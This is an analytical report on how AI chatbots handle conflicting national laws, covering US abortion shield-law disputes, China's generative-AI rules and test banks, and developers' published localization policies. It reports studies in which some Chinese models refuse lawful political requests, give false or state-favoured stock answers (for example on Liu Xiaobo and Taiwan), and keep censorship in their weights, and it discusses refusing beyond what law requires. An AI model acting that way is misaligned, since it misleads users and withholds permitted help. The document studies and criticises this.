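The usual compromise is geo-blocking, in which a service estimates where a visitor is and hides material only from people in places that forbid it. The Paris judge had asked Yahoo for something close to this. Each country's law then applies within its own borders, and an American can still see what a French user can't. Courts accept that some people will get past the block. The EU judges asked for measures that discourage access, knowing that a determined user would get around them.

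Geo-blocking works for a page or a link, which a company can identify once and then hide. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its developer has no fixed list of pages to block. For each country, the developer would need a filter or a trained model that recognizes forbidden content in any wording, and this system would probably also block some lawful answers.

The geo-blocking compromise also works better when an AI withholds content than when it defers to local law on moral questions. If a chatbot declines to write a satirical sketch for users in Pakistan, someone in Paris can still get it, and neither user is misled about what the AI would otherwise say. If the chatbot tells the user in Pakistan that the sketch would be wrong and the user in Paris that it would be fine, it contradicts itself, and geo-blocking only makes the contradiction harder to notice.

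### Disputes between American states

American states share a Constitution that protects speech and requires each state to respect the others' laws and court judgments. It also requires them to hand over suspects who have fled from another state. These rules spare the states some of the problems that arise between countries, but they have not settled which state's law applies when a doctor in one state mails a pill to a patient in another.

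The main precedent on sharing information about another state's laws is *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975). A Virginia newspaper ran an advertisement that said New York had no residency requirement for abortions and offered help arranging one there. Virginia prosecuted the editor, Jeffrey Bigelow, under a statute against encouraging abortion through a publication. The Supreme Court ruled for him, reasoning that Virginia could not prosecute its residents for going to New York for an abortion, and could not cite their welfare as a reason to keep them from learning what was lawful there.

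A chatbot that explains New York's abortion law to a Texan is acting much like Bigelow's newspaper. However, the advertised abortions were to take place in New York, and the Court ruled while *Roe* was still law. *Dobbs* did not overrule *Bigelow*, but a state that bans abortion could argue that *Bigelow* doesn't cover helping someone get pills to use in that state.

The doctors who prescribe those pills rely on shield laws. Runnels (2026), in *Federal court blocks rule that let Texans obtain out-of-state abortion pills*, counts 22 states with such laws. Only eight protect clinicians who prescribe by telehealth to patients in states with bans, according to WTOP News' *Judge refuses to block sending abortion pill by mail for now* (2026).

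New York's shield law has blocked an attempt by Texas to collect a judgment from a New York doctor. Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, who practices in New Paltz, for prescribing abortion pills remotely to a woman in the Dallas area. A Texas court entered a default judgment of $113,000 against her in February 2025, according to JURIST's *Judge dismisses Texas bid to enforce abortion judgment against New York doctor*. Texas needed New York officials to help collect the money, but the Ulster County clerk, Taylor Bruck, cited the shield law and refused to file the judgment, so Texas sued him too.

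Justice David Gandin dismissed that suit in October 2025. He found that Carpenter's services were legal in New York and fell "squarely within the definition of 'legally protected health activity,'" according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judge Rejects Texas' Efforts to Collect Abortion Pill Fine* (2025). He treated her as having practiced medicine in New York, while Texas treated her as having supplied drugs in Texas.

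Louisiana used criminal law instead, indicting Carpenter in January 2025. New York's governor refused to extradite her. The constitutional duty to hand over fugitives does little to help Louisiana, because Carpenter was in New York the whole time and so didn't flee Louisiana. Louisiana is also prosecuting a doctor in California, and WTOP News reported in April 2026 that neither New York nor California had been willing to hand over its doctor.

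On September 30, 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the US Supreme Court to strike down the telehealth shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. According to National Law Review's *Attorneys General of Three States File Two Sweeping Lawsuits*, the three states argue that the shield laws show unconstitutional hostility to other states' laws and deny those states equal sovereignty. They also argue that the laws promote an illegal interstate trade and are a public nuisance, like pollution that drifts across a border. A companion suit in Louisiana federal court names about 30 providers, organizations and pharmacies.

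Which law applies depends largely on where the medical care takes place. National Law Review notes that telehealth rules have long treated care as taking place where the patient is, which favors Louisiana. But a patient may take the two drugs in different places, and the pregnancy may end in a third. The shield-law states can reply that they regulate only what clinicians do inside their own borders.

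In their *Brief in Opposition* of November 30, New York, Massachusetts and California (2026) argue that the Supreme Court should not take the case because other courts can hear these disputes, the three plaintiff states have not shown that the shield laws caused their injuries, and the claims lack merit. The precedents they cite include *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), which recognized that a state need not enforce another state's penal laws. Lawyers can argue over whether the Texas judgment against Carpenter is penal.

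The Court had not said by early December whether it would hear the case. *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson, 2026) reported on December 3 that 18 Republican attorneys general and 52 Republican members of Congress had filed briefs urging the Court to hear it.

On November 20, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton dropped two lawsuits against providers in California and Delaware, and his elected successor has promised not to sue out-of-state doctors over abortion pills, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Paxton drops lawsuits against providers accused of illegally sending abortion pills*. Neither suit involved Carpenter. Private citizens can still sue under Texas's House Bill 7, and Truthout's *Texas Drops Lawsuits Against Out-of-State Abortion Providers* reports that a man in Galveston County is suing one of the same California doctors. A supplier's legal risk in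 Texas can therefore change with an election even when the statute stays the same.

### A Texan in New York

Suppose a woman who lives in Texas is visiting New York. She asks a chatbot how she can get abortion pills to use when she is back home. A California company made the chatbot, and its model is running on a server in Virginia. The connecting factors give the following results.

| Connecting factor | Place | Position of that place's law |
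|---|---|---|
| User's location | New York | Abortion is legal, and the shield law protects clinicians who prescribe to patients elsewhere. |
| User's home | Texas | Supplying the pills is illegal, but the patient herself is exempt from suits under House Bill 7. |
| Developer, who is also the deployer here | California | Abortion is legal, with a telehealth shield law. |
| Server | Virginia | Abortion is legal, and voters protected it in the state constitution in November 2026. |
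| Where the system operates | Unclear | She reads the answer in New York, but the computation happens in Virginia. |
| People affected | Mainly Texas | She will take the pills there, and Texas also claims an interest in protecting the fetus. |

The AI may not even know which places are involved. If the user hadn't mentioned her home, a system that relied on geolocation would have treated her as a New Yorker. If she had mentioned it but used a VPN, the system might have placed her in Oregon. If the cloud provider had moved her request to a data center in Dallas, the server's location would have pointed to Texas law instead of Virginia law.

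The AI can report the law without choosing between these places. A useful answer would tell her that New York clinicians can lawfully prescribe to her while she is there, that Texas prohibits supplying the pills, and that House Bill 7 lets people sue prescribers and distributors but not patients. It would also warn her that the law on mailed pills is unsettled. On May 1, 2026, a federal appeals court suspended the rule that allowed clinicians to prescribe mifepristone, one of the two drugs, without seeing the patient in person, and the manufacturers immediately appealed to the Supreme Court. The *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* from Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama cites a later Supreme Court decision in that dispute, from which Justice Samuel Alito dissented. His dissent suggests that the suspension did not last. A legal database last updated in early May could therefore have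 misinformed her.

Whether the company should withhold the answer depends on whether any of these states forbids it. New York, California and Virginia don't. Texas might object to a reply that helps her arrange a supply, but *Bigelow* gives the company a good argument that it may at least describe what New York allows. So the company has little legal reason to withhold general information, and somewhat more reason to be careful about connecting her with a particular supplier.

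Compliance becomes an issue if she asks an AI agent to order the pills and send them to her house. The agent would then be helping to deliver drugs to a state that prohibits their supply, and the destination matters much more than where she made the request. If the agent instead books an appointment at a Manhattan clinic, there is a better case for applying New York's law. A connecting factor based on where each act takes place handles both requests more sensibly than one that assigns the whole conversation to a single state.

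Suppose she asks whether taking the pills would be wrong. Under moral deference, the laws of New York, California and Virginia would all lead the AI toward saying that the choice is hers, while Texas law would lead it toward saying that there is good reason to think the abortion wrong. Counting states would be silly, since Virginia is involved only because of a data center. Weighing contacts as the court did in *Babcock* would probably favor Texas, where she lives and plans to end the pregnancy. Even then, as with the French statute, the AI couldn't tell from the text why the legislature exempted her while allowing suits against her supplier.

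### Choosing a law without endorsing it

Connecting factors help people predict which rules will bind them, discourage litigants from shopping for a favorable court, and keep states from interfering too much in one another's affairs. These reasons have little to do with whether the chosen law is morally right. The Alabama judges who rejected the brakeman's claim under Mississippi law were not agreeing with Mississippi about what railroads owe their workers. Alabama's own legislature had taken the opposite view.

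Under the public policy exception, courts may also refuse to apply a foreign law that offends the forum's most basic ideas of justice, even when the usual connecting factor points to it. The exception implies that a connection to a place is not enough to make its law worth following.

An AI agent shipping a package can therefore use a good connecting factor to determine which state's rules to obey. But that factor gives the AI no reason to change its view of abortion when the user flies to another state or the cloud provider moves her request to another data center. An appeal to democracy doesn't settle which state should prevail either. Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama complain that shield laws override "democratically enacted laws," but elected legislators also passed New York's shield law.

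## What do China and other governments require AI systems to say or withhold?

Several governments now make demands about AI output itself, whereas laws on abortion, marriage and blasphemy were written for people and apply to chatbots only indirectly. China's demands are the most detailed, covering both the questions a model must refuse and the subjects it must be willing to discuss. Turkey, India, Vietnam and the United States have relied on narrower tools, such as court orders, official warnings and the terms of government contracts.

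### China's Interim Measures

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the country's main rule on chatbots and image generators, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration is the internet regulator, and the other six included the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The rule took effect on August 15.

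The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They therefore rely on the user's location, one of the connecting factors in the previous section. A foreign company that serves users in China must comply, and Article 20 allows the regulator to have its service blocked if it doesn't. The Measures do not cover a Shanghai company whose chatbot serves only customers in Brazil, or a laboratory that uses its model only internally. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese language model before release, but this is too broad, because a model that nobody offers to the public in mainland China is exempt.

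Article 4 of the *Interim Measures* binds users of these services as well as the companies that provide them. It requires both to adhere to the socialist core values and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Other clauses in the article cover discrimination, intellectual property and privacy, and would look ordinary in most countries.

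The Communist Party announced the twelve socialist core values in 2012. Four describe the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four describe society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four describe the good citizen (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). The list of prohibited content has far more practical effect than these values. It bars a chatbot from criticizing the government for a lack of freedom or democracy, which the values, read literally, would allow.

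The Measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below a statute, and China's legislature, the National People's Congress, did not pass them. They cite as their legal basis the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, both passed by the Congress's standing committee, among other statutes. Article 21 relies on those statutes for penalties. The Cybersecurity Law already forbids people to use the internet to incite subversion or separatism, so the core of Article 4 has a basis in statute.

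The Measures therefore count as enacted law, but they were not enacted democratically, because the Party controls who can stand for the Congress and citizens vote directly only for the lowest tiers of local congresses. An AI that deferred only to a legislature's own decisions would find a general ban on incitement, but no vote by the Congress on what a chatbot may say about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

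### How the values become a test

To test a model for answers "harming the nation's image," a developer needs to know which answers count. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) made the requirement testable. Members of TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafted the document with companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, and with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards on behalf of European standards bodies, says it sets the benchmark for the security assessment that Article 17 of the Measures requires.

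The document lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the image of the state, promoting obscenity, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
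| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine |

The first group mixes political offenses with pornography and incitement to ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict. A high pass rate on that group therefore doesn't measure how much political speech a model suppresses.

Developers have to write three banks of test questions and then sample from them:

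- at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of every risk.
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. When testers draw 300, the model must refuse at least 95 percent.
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse. When testers draw 300, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The third question bank must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs." The model may decline no more than 15 of 300 questions on permitted subjects, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything about politics. Its answers must also avoid harming the image of the state. Together, these requirements pressure a developer to have an approved answer ready, rather than only withhold information.

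The limit on over-refusal protects users less than it seems to, because the developer writes the test questions and the document doesn't require any of them to be critical of the government. A model could answer every test question about China's system of congresses and still refuse to help someone write a complaint about that system.

TC260 also requires developers to reject any training data source in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy," and bars them from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. If a user enters forbidden material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must take measures such as suspending the service. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model (a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks) must choose one already on file with the regulator.

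The State Administration for Market Regulation then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Its drafting organizations now include DeepSeek, the company behind the R1 reasoning model. The 31 risks, the sizes of the question banks and the percentages are the same as before. The 90 percent pass rate for safe answers remains in the main text, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix headed "for reference." The list of risks, which was binding in 2024, is now in a reference appendix too.

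Other details became looser. Developers now set their own threshold for suspending users, and the section on training data no longer contains the clause about blocked information. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The English translation's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. But a recommended standard can still matter a great deal if the regulator uses it to decide which services may launch.

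### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. This category is broad enough to include any popular chatbot. Under the 2024 document, the developer may assess itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal side must sign the report and take responsibility for it. A company may report that it fails some requirements if it explains what it has done and how it plans to meet them.

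Officials have other checks besides these reports. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which says that special teams from the regulator audit models to see whether they answer politically sensitive queries appropriately. Pan and Xu also describe a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. Beijing's authorities reported afterwards that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

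According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. The filing works much like a license because, as CEIAS notes, a service must complete it before opening to the public.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. It commits the state in general terms to supporting AI research and supervising the risks of AI. The Measures are still the legal basis for the filing system.

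### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of Llama and GPT). The questions concerned events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and people and topics whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

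BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent.

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they may not notice a false answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship by stating that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong in only about 8 percent of cases, so errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals.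 Some errors are probably ordinary mistakes by models with little information about the subject.

Chinese models might also refuse more for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as weaker technology or different training data. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 less sensitive questions from the set, and the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably. They also found that the language used, Chinese or English, made less difference than the model's country of origin. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least. This suggests that the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness instead. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, and they chose the questions in June of that year.

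In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and came closer to identifying what triggers a refusal. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

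| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one example, Kimi gave a user a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When the user asked for the same help in a Chinese city, Kimi declined and recommended official channels. A generally cautious model would have treated the two petitions alike. The American models were also more reluctant when a request concerned China, but the difference was much smaller, so some of this caution has other causes.

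The Chinese models also refused requests about organizing more often than requests that only expressed criticism. They refused 24 percent of requests that only expressed support for the government, but 54 percent of those that asked for help mobilizing people in support of it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models refused criticism more often than that research would suggest, rejecting 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without asking anyone to act.

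The same study offers little support for the broader claim that Chinese models are unusually likely to refuse political requests. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of harmful non-political ones. The Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse political requests was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that these models treat China differently from other countries is much stronger.

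Refusal rates can also miss subtler censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to an official channel, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only explicit refusals in Chinese would therefore make these models look more helpful than they are.

### What remains when the model leaves China

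A Chinese chatbot can withhold an answer either because a filter on the provider's servers blocks the question or the reply, or because the developer trained the model to avoid the subject. Restrictions learned in training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can run those models on a computer outside China. Models run this way don't use the provider's filter, but they keep any restrictions they learned in training.

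Filters are easiest to notice when they block harmless questions by mistake. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about company reports. Three versions of DeepSeek, running on DeepSeek's own service, refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. The questions were about topics such as revenue growth, but the annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's filter returned the error "Content Exists Risk." Such failures were rare, with 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts across the Chinese models.

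Other providers also filter prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of tests on Taiwan's sovereignty, found that some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max produced a server error, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help with influence campaigns. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, blocked 55 of the benchmark's 200 prompts critical of China before the model could respond. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless political prompts but only 18 percent of the China-critical ones. The benchmark reports blocking by the provider only for Kimi, so most of DeepSeek's drop probably comes from the model itself.

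The best evidence of censorship in a model's weights concerns DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 withheld political answers even when they ran it away from DeepSeek's servers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered this behavior and that three non-Chinese models had not flagged as unsafe. R1 almost always skipped its usual visible reasoning on these prompts and gave a stock passage favorable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Only 2.7 percent of the responses were outright refusals.

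One would expect that pattern from a test that penalizes refusing too much as well as too little, though nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm that the test caused it. The 10,030 prompts also can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors its answers in ordinary use, because Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that had triggered censorship.

A later study, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. If the censorship were entirely in the weights, the Amazon copy should have shown it too. The two studies' results may differ partly because the earlier one selected prompts known to trigger censorship, while this one measured how far answers diverged across a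 general set of questions. How a host sets up a model may also affect its answers.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is trained into the model but isn't permanent. Independent groups have retrained the published weights on factual answers, and the resulting versions refuse far fewer political questions while reasoning about as well as the original. A foreign operator that runs the weights itself avoids the blocking on the provider's servers, but its model can keep the trained behavior unless the operator removes it. A Brazilian company that builds a school tutor on R1 may therefore teach Beijing's position on Taiwan even though no Chinese rule applies to the company.

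Chinese information control also affects models built outside Chinese rules. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China's media’ finds that AI models can't hallucinate ...*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The most likely explanation is that state media supply much of the Chinese text these models learn from, which could happen without any regulator giving OpenAI or Anthropic an order.

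Heavy refusal in the home language also occurs outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Some of these refusals may reflect only a lack of information about the person.

### Turkey, India, Vietnam and the United States

The other four countries have no comparable set of test questions. Their governments have used laws that predate chatbots or powers that legislatures gave them for other purposes.

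| Measure | What it requires | Who issued it | Elected body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, order against Grok posts (July 2025) | Blocking of particular posts within Turkey | A criminal court, at prosecutors' request | Parliament passed the underlying statutes |
| India, advisory after a Gemini answer (March 2024) | At first, government permission for unreliable models, later only labels and warnings | The electronics and IT ministry | A minister in an elected government, with no vote in parliament on the advisory |
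| Vietnam, offenses against the state | Silence about forbidden political content, on pain of prison | The National Assembly | An assembly whose candidates the Communist Party vets |
| United States, order on "woke AI" (July 2025) | Neutrality in language models that federal agencies buy | The president | An elected president, with no vote in Congress on the order |

The Turkish court could act against Grok because Grok publishes its replies on the social network X, where each reply has a URL that a company can block. Insulting the president carries up to four years in prison under Turkey's penal code, and a 1951 law protects Atatürk's memory. Parliament passed both laws. The order gave xAI no general standard for what Grok may say in future, so the company has to guess from the posts the court blocked.

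In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described some of his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's IT rules and several provisions of its criminal law. The rule he cited tells platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing unlawful material, so it fits poorly with text written by the company's own model. Google responded that Gemini was not always reliable on current events and political topics.

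On March 1 the ministry advised large platforms to get explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels on possibly unreliable output. Lawyers doubted that either advisory was binding. But a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users has good reason to avoid a second quarrel with the government, so even an advisory with no clear legal force can change a model's answers about a prime minister. An AI that defers to law has less reason to follow such an advisory, because no legislature voted on it and no court has tested it.

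Vietnam's existing penal code is broad enough to cover political answers from AI systems. Article 117 punishes making, storing or spreading information for the purpose of opposing the state, normally with five to twelve years in prison and in serious cases with up to twenty. Article 331 covers "abusing democratic freedoms" to harm the interests of the state. Both can apply to a person who posts a chatbot's criticism of the Party, just as they apply to someone who writes their own. As with Pakistan's blasphemy law, the user is easier to prosecute than a developer abroad. Unlike China's Measures, these articles are full statutes enacted by the National Assembly, but since that is a one-party assembly, they are no better evidence of what voters want.

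The American order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is the only one of the four that is intended to make models more neutral. President Trump signed it on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking," a model must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality," developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

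The order is less neutral than the second principle suggests. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favor, but names no equivalent from the political right. It also counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that dogma. Whether systemic racism exists is partly an empirical question, so an agency that treated every mention of it as ideology could enforce the second principle at the expense of the first.

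The order leaves companies much freer than China's rules do. It applies only to what the government buys, so a developer that doesn't want federal contracts can ignore it. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and under the order officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The order contains no question bank or required refusal rate. The main sanction is that a vendor pays to decommission its system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem.

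## What do AI developers promise about local law, and what do their models do?

Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should obey a country's legal restrictions within certain limits and tell users when they have left something out because of them. Such rules can only cover restrictions that a company knows about and chooses to apply. In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from six companies. Several models refused to help criticize governments that punish criticism, even though the requests came from Australia.

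### OpenAI's rules on local law

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. That version groups its guidance under five values, including honesty, reducing harm and staying faithful to what people intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually targets behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that those models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

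OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) opens with what the company calls red-line principles, some of which apply to every use of its models. OpenAI will not let anyone use the models for severe harms such as genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance, or to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. It also commits to protecting privacy.

Other red-line principles cover only products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They promise users easy access to safety-critical information and openness about the rules behind a model's behavior, including significant changes made because of local law. In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the October 2026 revision with the previous version and reports that the red-line principles are unchanged.

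The consumer principles also limit localization, which means adapting a general model to one country's language, law and norms. OpenAI gives each of its instructions a level of authority. The weakest are guidelines, which a model may drop when the context suggests it. For example, a model may swear if a user asks for a realistic pirate, despite the guideline against swearing. Objectivity ranks one level higher, so only an explicit instruction can set it aside. Localization may change only guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance."

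Because of that exception, a government can get content removed by passing a law against insulting the nation. If it only asks OpenAI to make ChatGPT more respectful of national feeling, it should get no more than a change of tone.

A later section of the 2025 version, "Comply with applicable laws," explains how the exception works. The model should operate within the law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. Kolt and colleagues included both locations in their list of connecting factors, but the section does not rank them. It also does not distinguish a statute passed by an elected parliament from a king's decree. Where the red-line principles require it, however, the model will still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse a request, regardless of local law. If a country treated advice on preventing HIV as promotion of homosexuality, for instance,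 ChatGPT should presumably still give the advice.

When the law does require a change, the model must mark it in every affected response. It must tell the user what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information, and identify anything it added. Under Uganda's law against promoting homosexuality, for example, a user might take an AI's silence for agreement, and a notice that the law prevents a fuller answer makes that mistake less likely. But a government could forbid the notice too, and the promise to mark omissions would then conflict with the promise to obey the law.

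OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026), a statement on localization, repeats the pledge and adds that in ChatGPT localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented." That sentence has no exception for legal compliance, although the next commitment allows for omissions required by law. The two seem hard to reconcile, because an answer about a king that leaves out every criticism of him is unbalanced, even with a notice attached.

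The same statement describes locally relevant AI as reflecting "cultural norms and values." Its one concrete example, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia built around the local curriculum and teaching methods, is uncontroversial. It doesn't show whether a model can reflect a country's values on abortion or blasphemy without changing the balance of its answers.

OpenAI promises compliance and, where a law demands it, withholding, but not moral deference. Its default of objectivity works against deference. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version keeps this default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference merely from what it thinks someone wants to hear. A model following this rule could not assume that a user in Houston wants the Texas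 legislature's view of abortion.

OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow a ranking of instructions. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Deferring to legislatures would leave those judgments to others, but OpenAI would still have to make a moral judgment about which legislatures count.

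### The UAE's version of ChatGPT

On the day OpenAI published its localization statement, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with Abu Dhabi's G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is a much harder case than Estonia. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. An investment company backed by G42 had bought a stake in OpenAI the previous October.

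One of the two products in the report is a specialized chatbot for the Emirati government's own use. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model, training it further on selected material, so that it speaks the local Arabic dialect and perhaps observes content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to build, because it is a single anonymous account of what the customer wanted while the details were still undecided.

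The other product is the ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI would continue to offer to the public in the UAE. It would work much as it does elsewhere except where Emirati law prohibits content, and OpenAI planned to tell users when such a restriction applied.

The pledges protect users of the public version better than users of the government version. A tool that a government buys for its officials is not a direct-to-consumer product, and OpenAI encourages but does not require business customers to follow its extra principles for consumer products. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also override the objectivity default with an explicit instruction, so an Emirati ministry could ask for an assistant that favors the monarchy, just as a political party could ask for one that favors its manifesto.

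The duty to mark omissions might not help, because it covers changes that the law requires, not those that a customer prefers. The red lines against manipulation and against eroding civic participation would still apply, and would matter most if officials used the assistant to write material for the public.

For the global product, the difficulty is applying a restriction no more broadly than the law requires. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights is told that the request violates the law. But asking what rights gay people have does not promote anything, and an accurate answer may not either. If ChatGPT refused the question, it would withhold more than the law forbids and misinform the user about what the law says.

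Albergotti also points out that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and that users can sometimes trick it into ignoring its restrictions. A company trying to guarantee that its chatbot never breaks a vague speech law has an incentive to block more than the law prohibits.

### What other developers publish

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the difference. The January 2026 version of the constitution includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values for Claude to weigh. It also offers three questions for judging whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately: whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether the person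 acts openly. Claude is meant to support checks and balances whether or not the law requires them.

Those three questions come closer than anything in OpenAI's rules to addressing who made a law and how. A military ruler's decree would do badly on all three. But Anthropic wrote them mainly for requests that might help someone seize or entrench power, such as planning a coup. Using them to decide whether to respect a country's blasphemy law would take them well beyond that purpose. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with in ordinary refusals, even if it doesn't explain why. OpenAI goes further for legal restrictions by pledging that users will also learn the reason.

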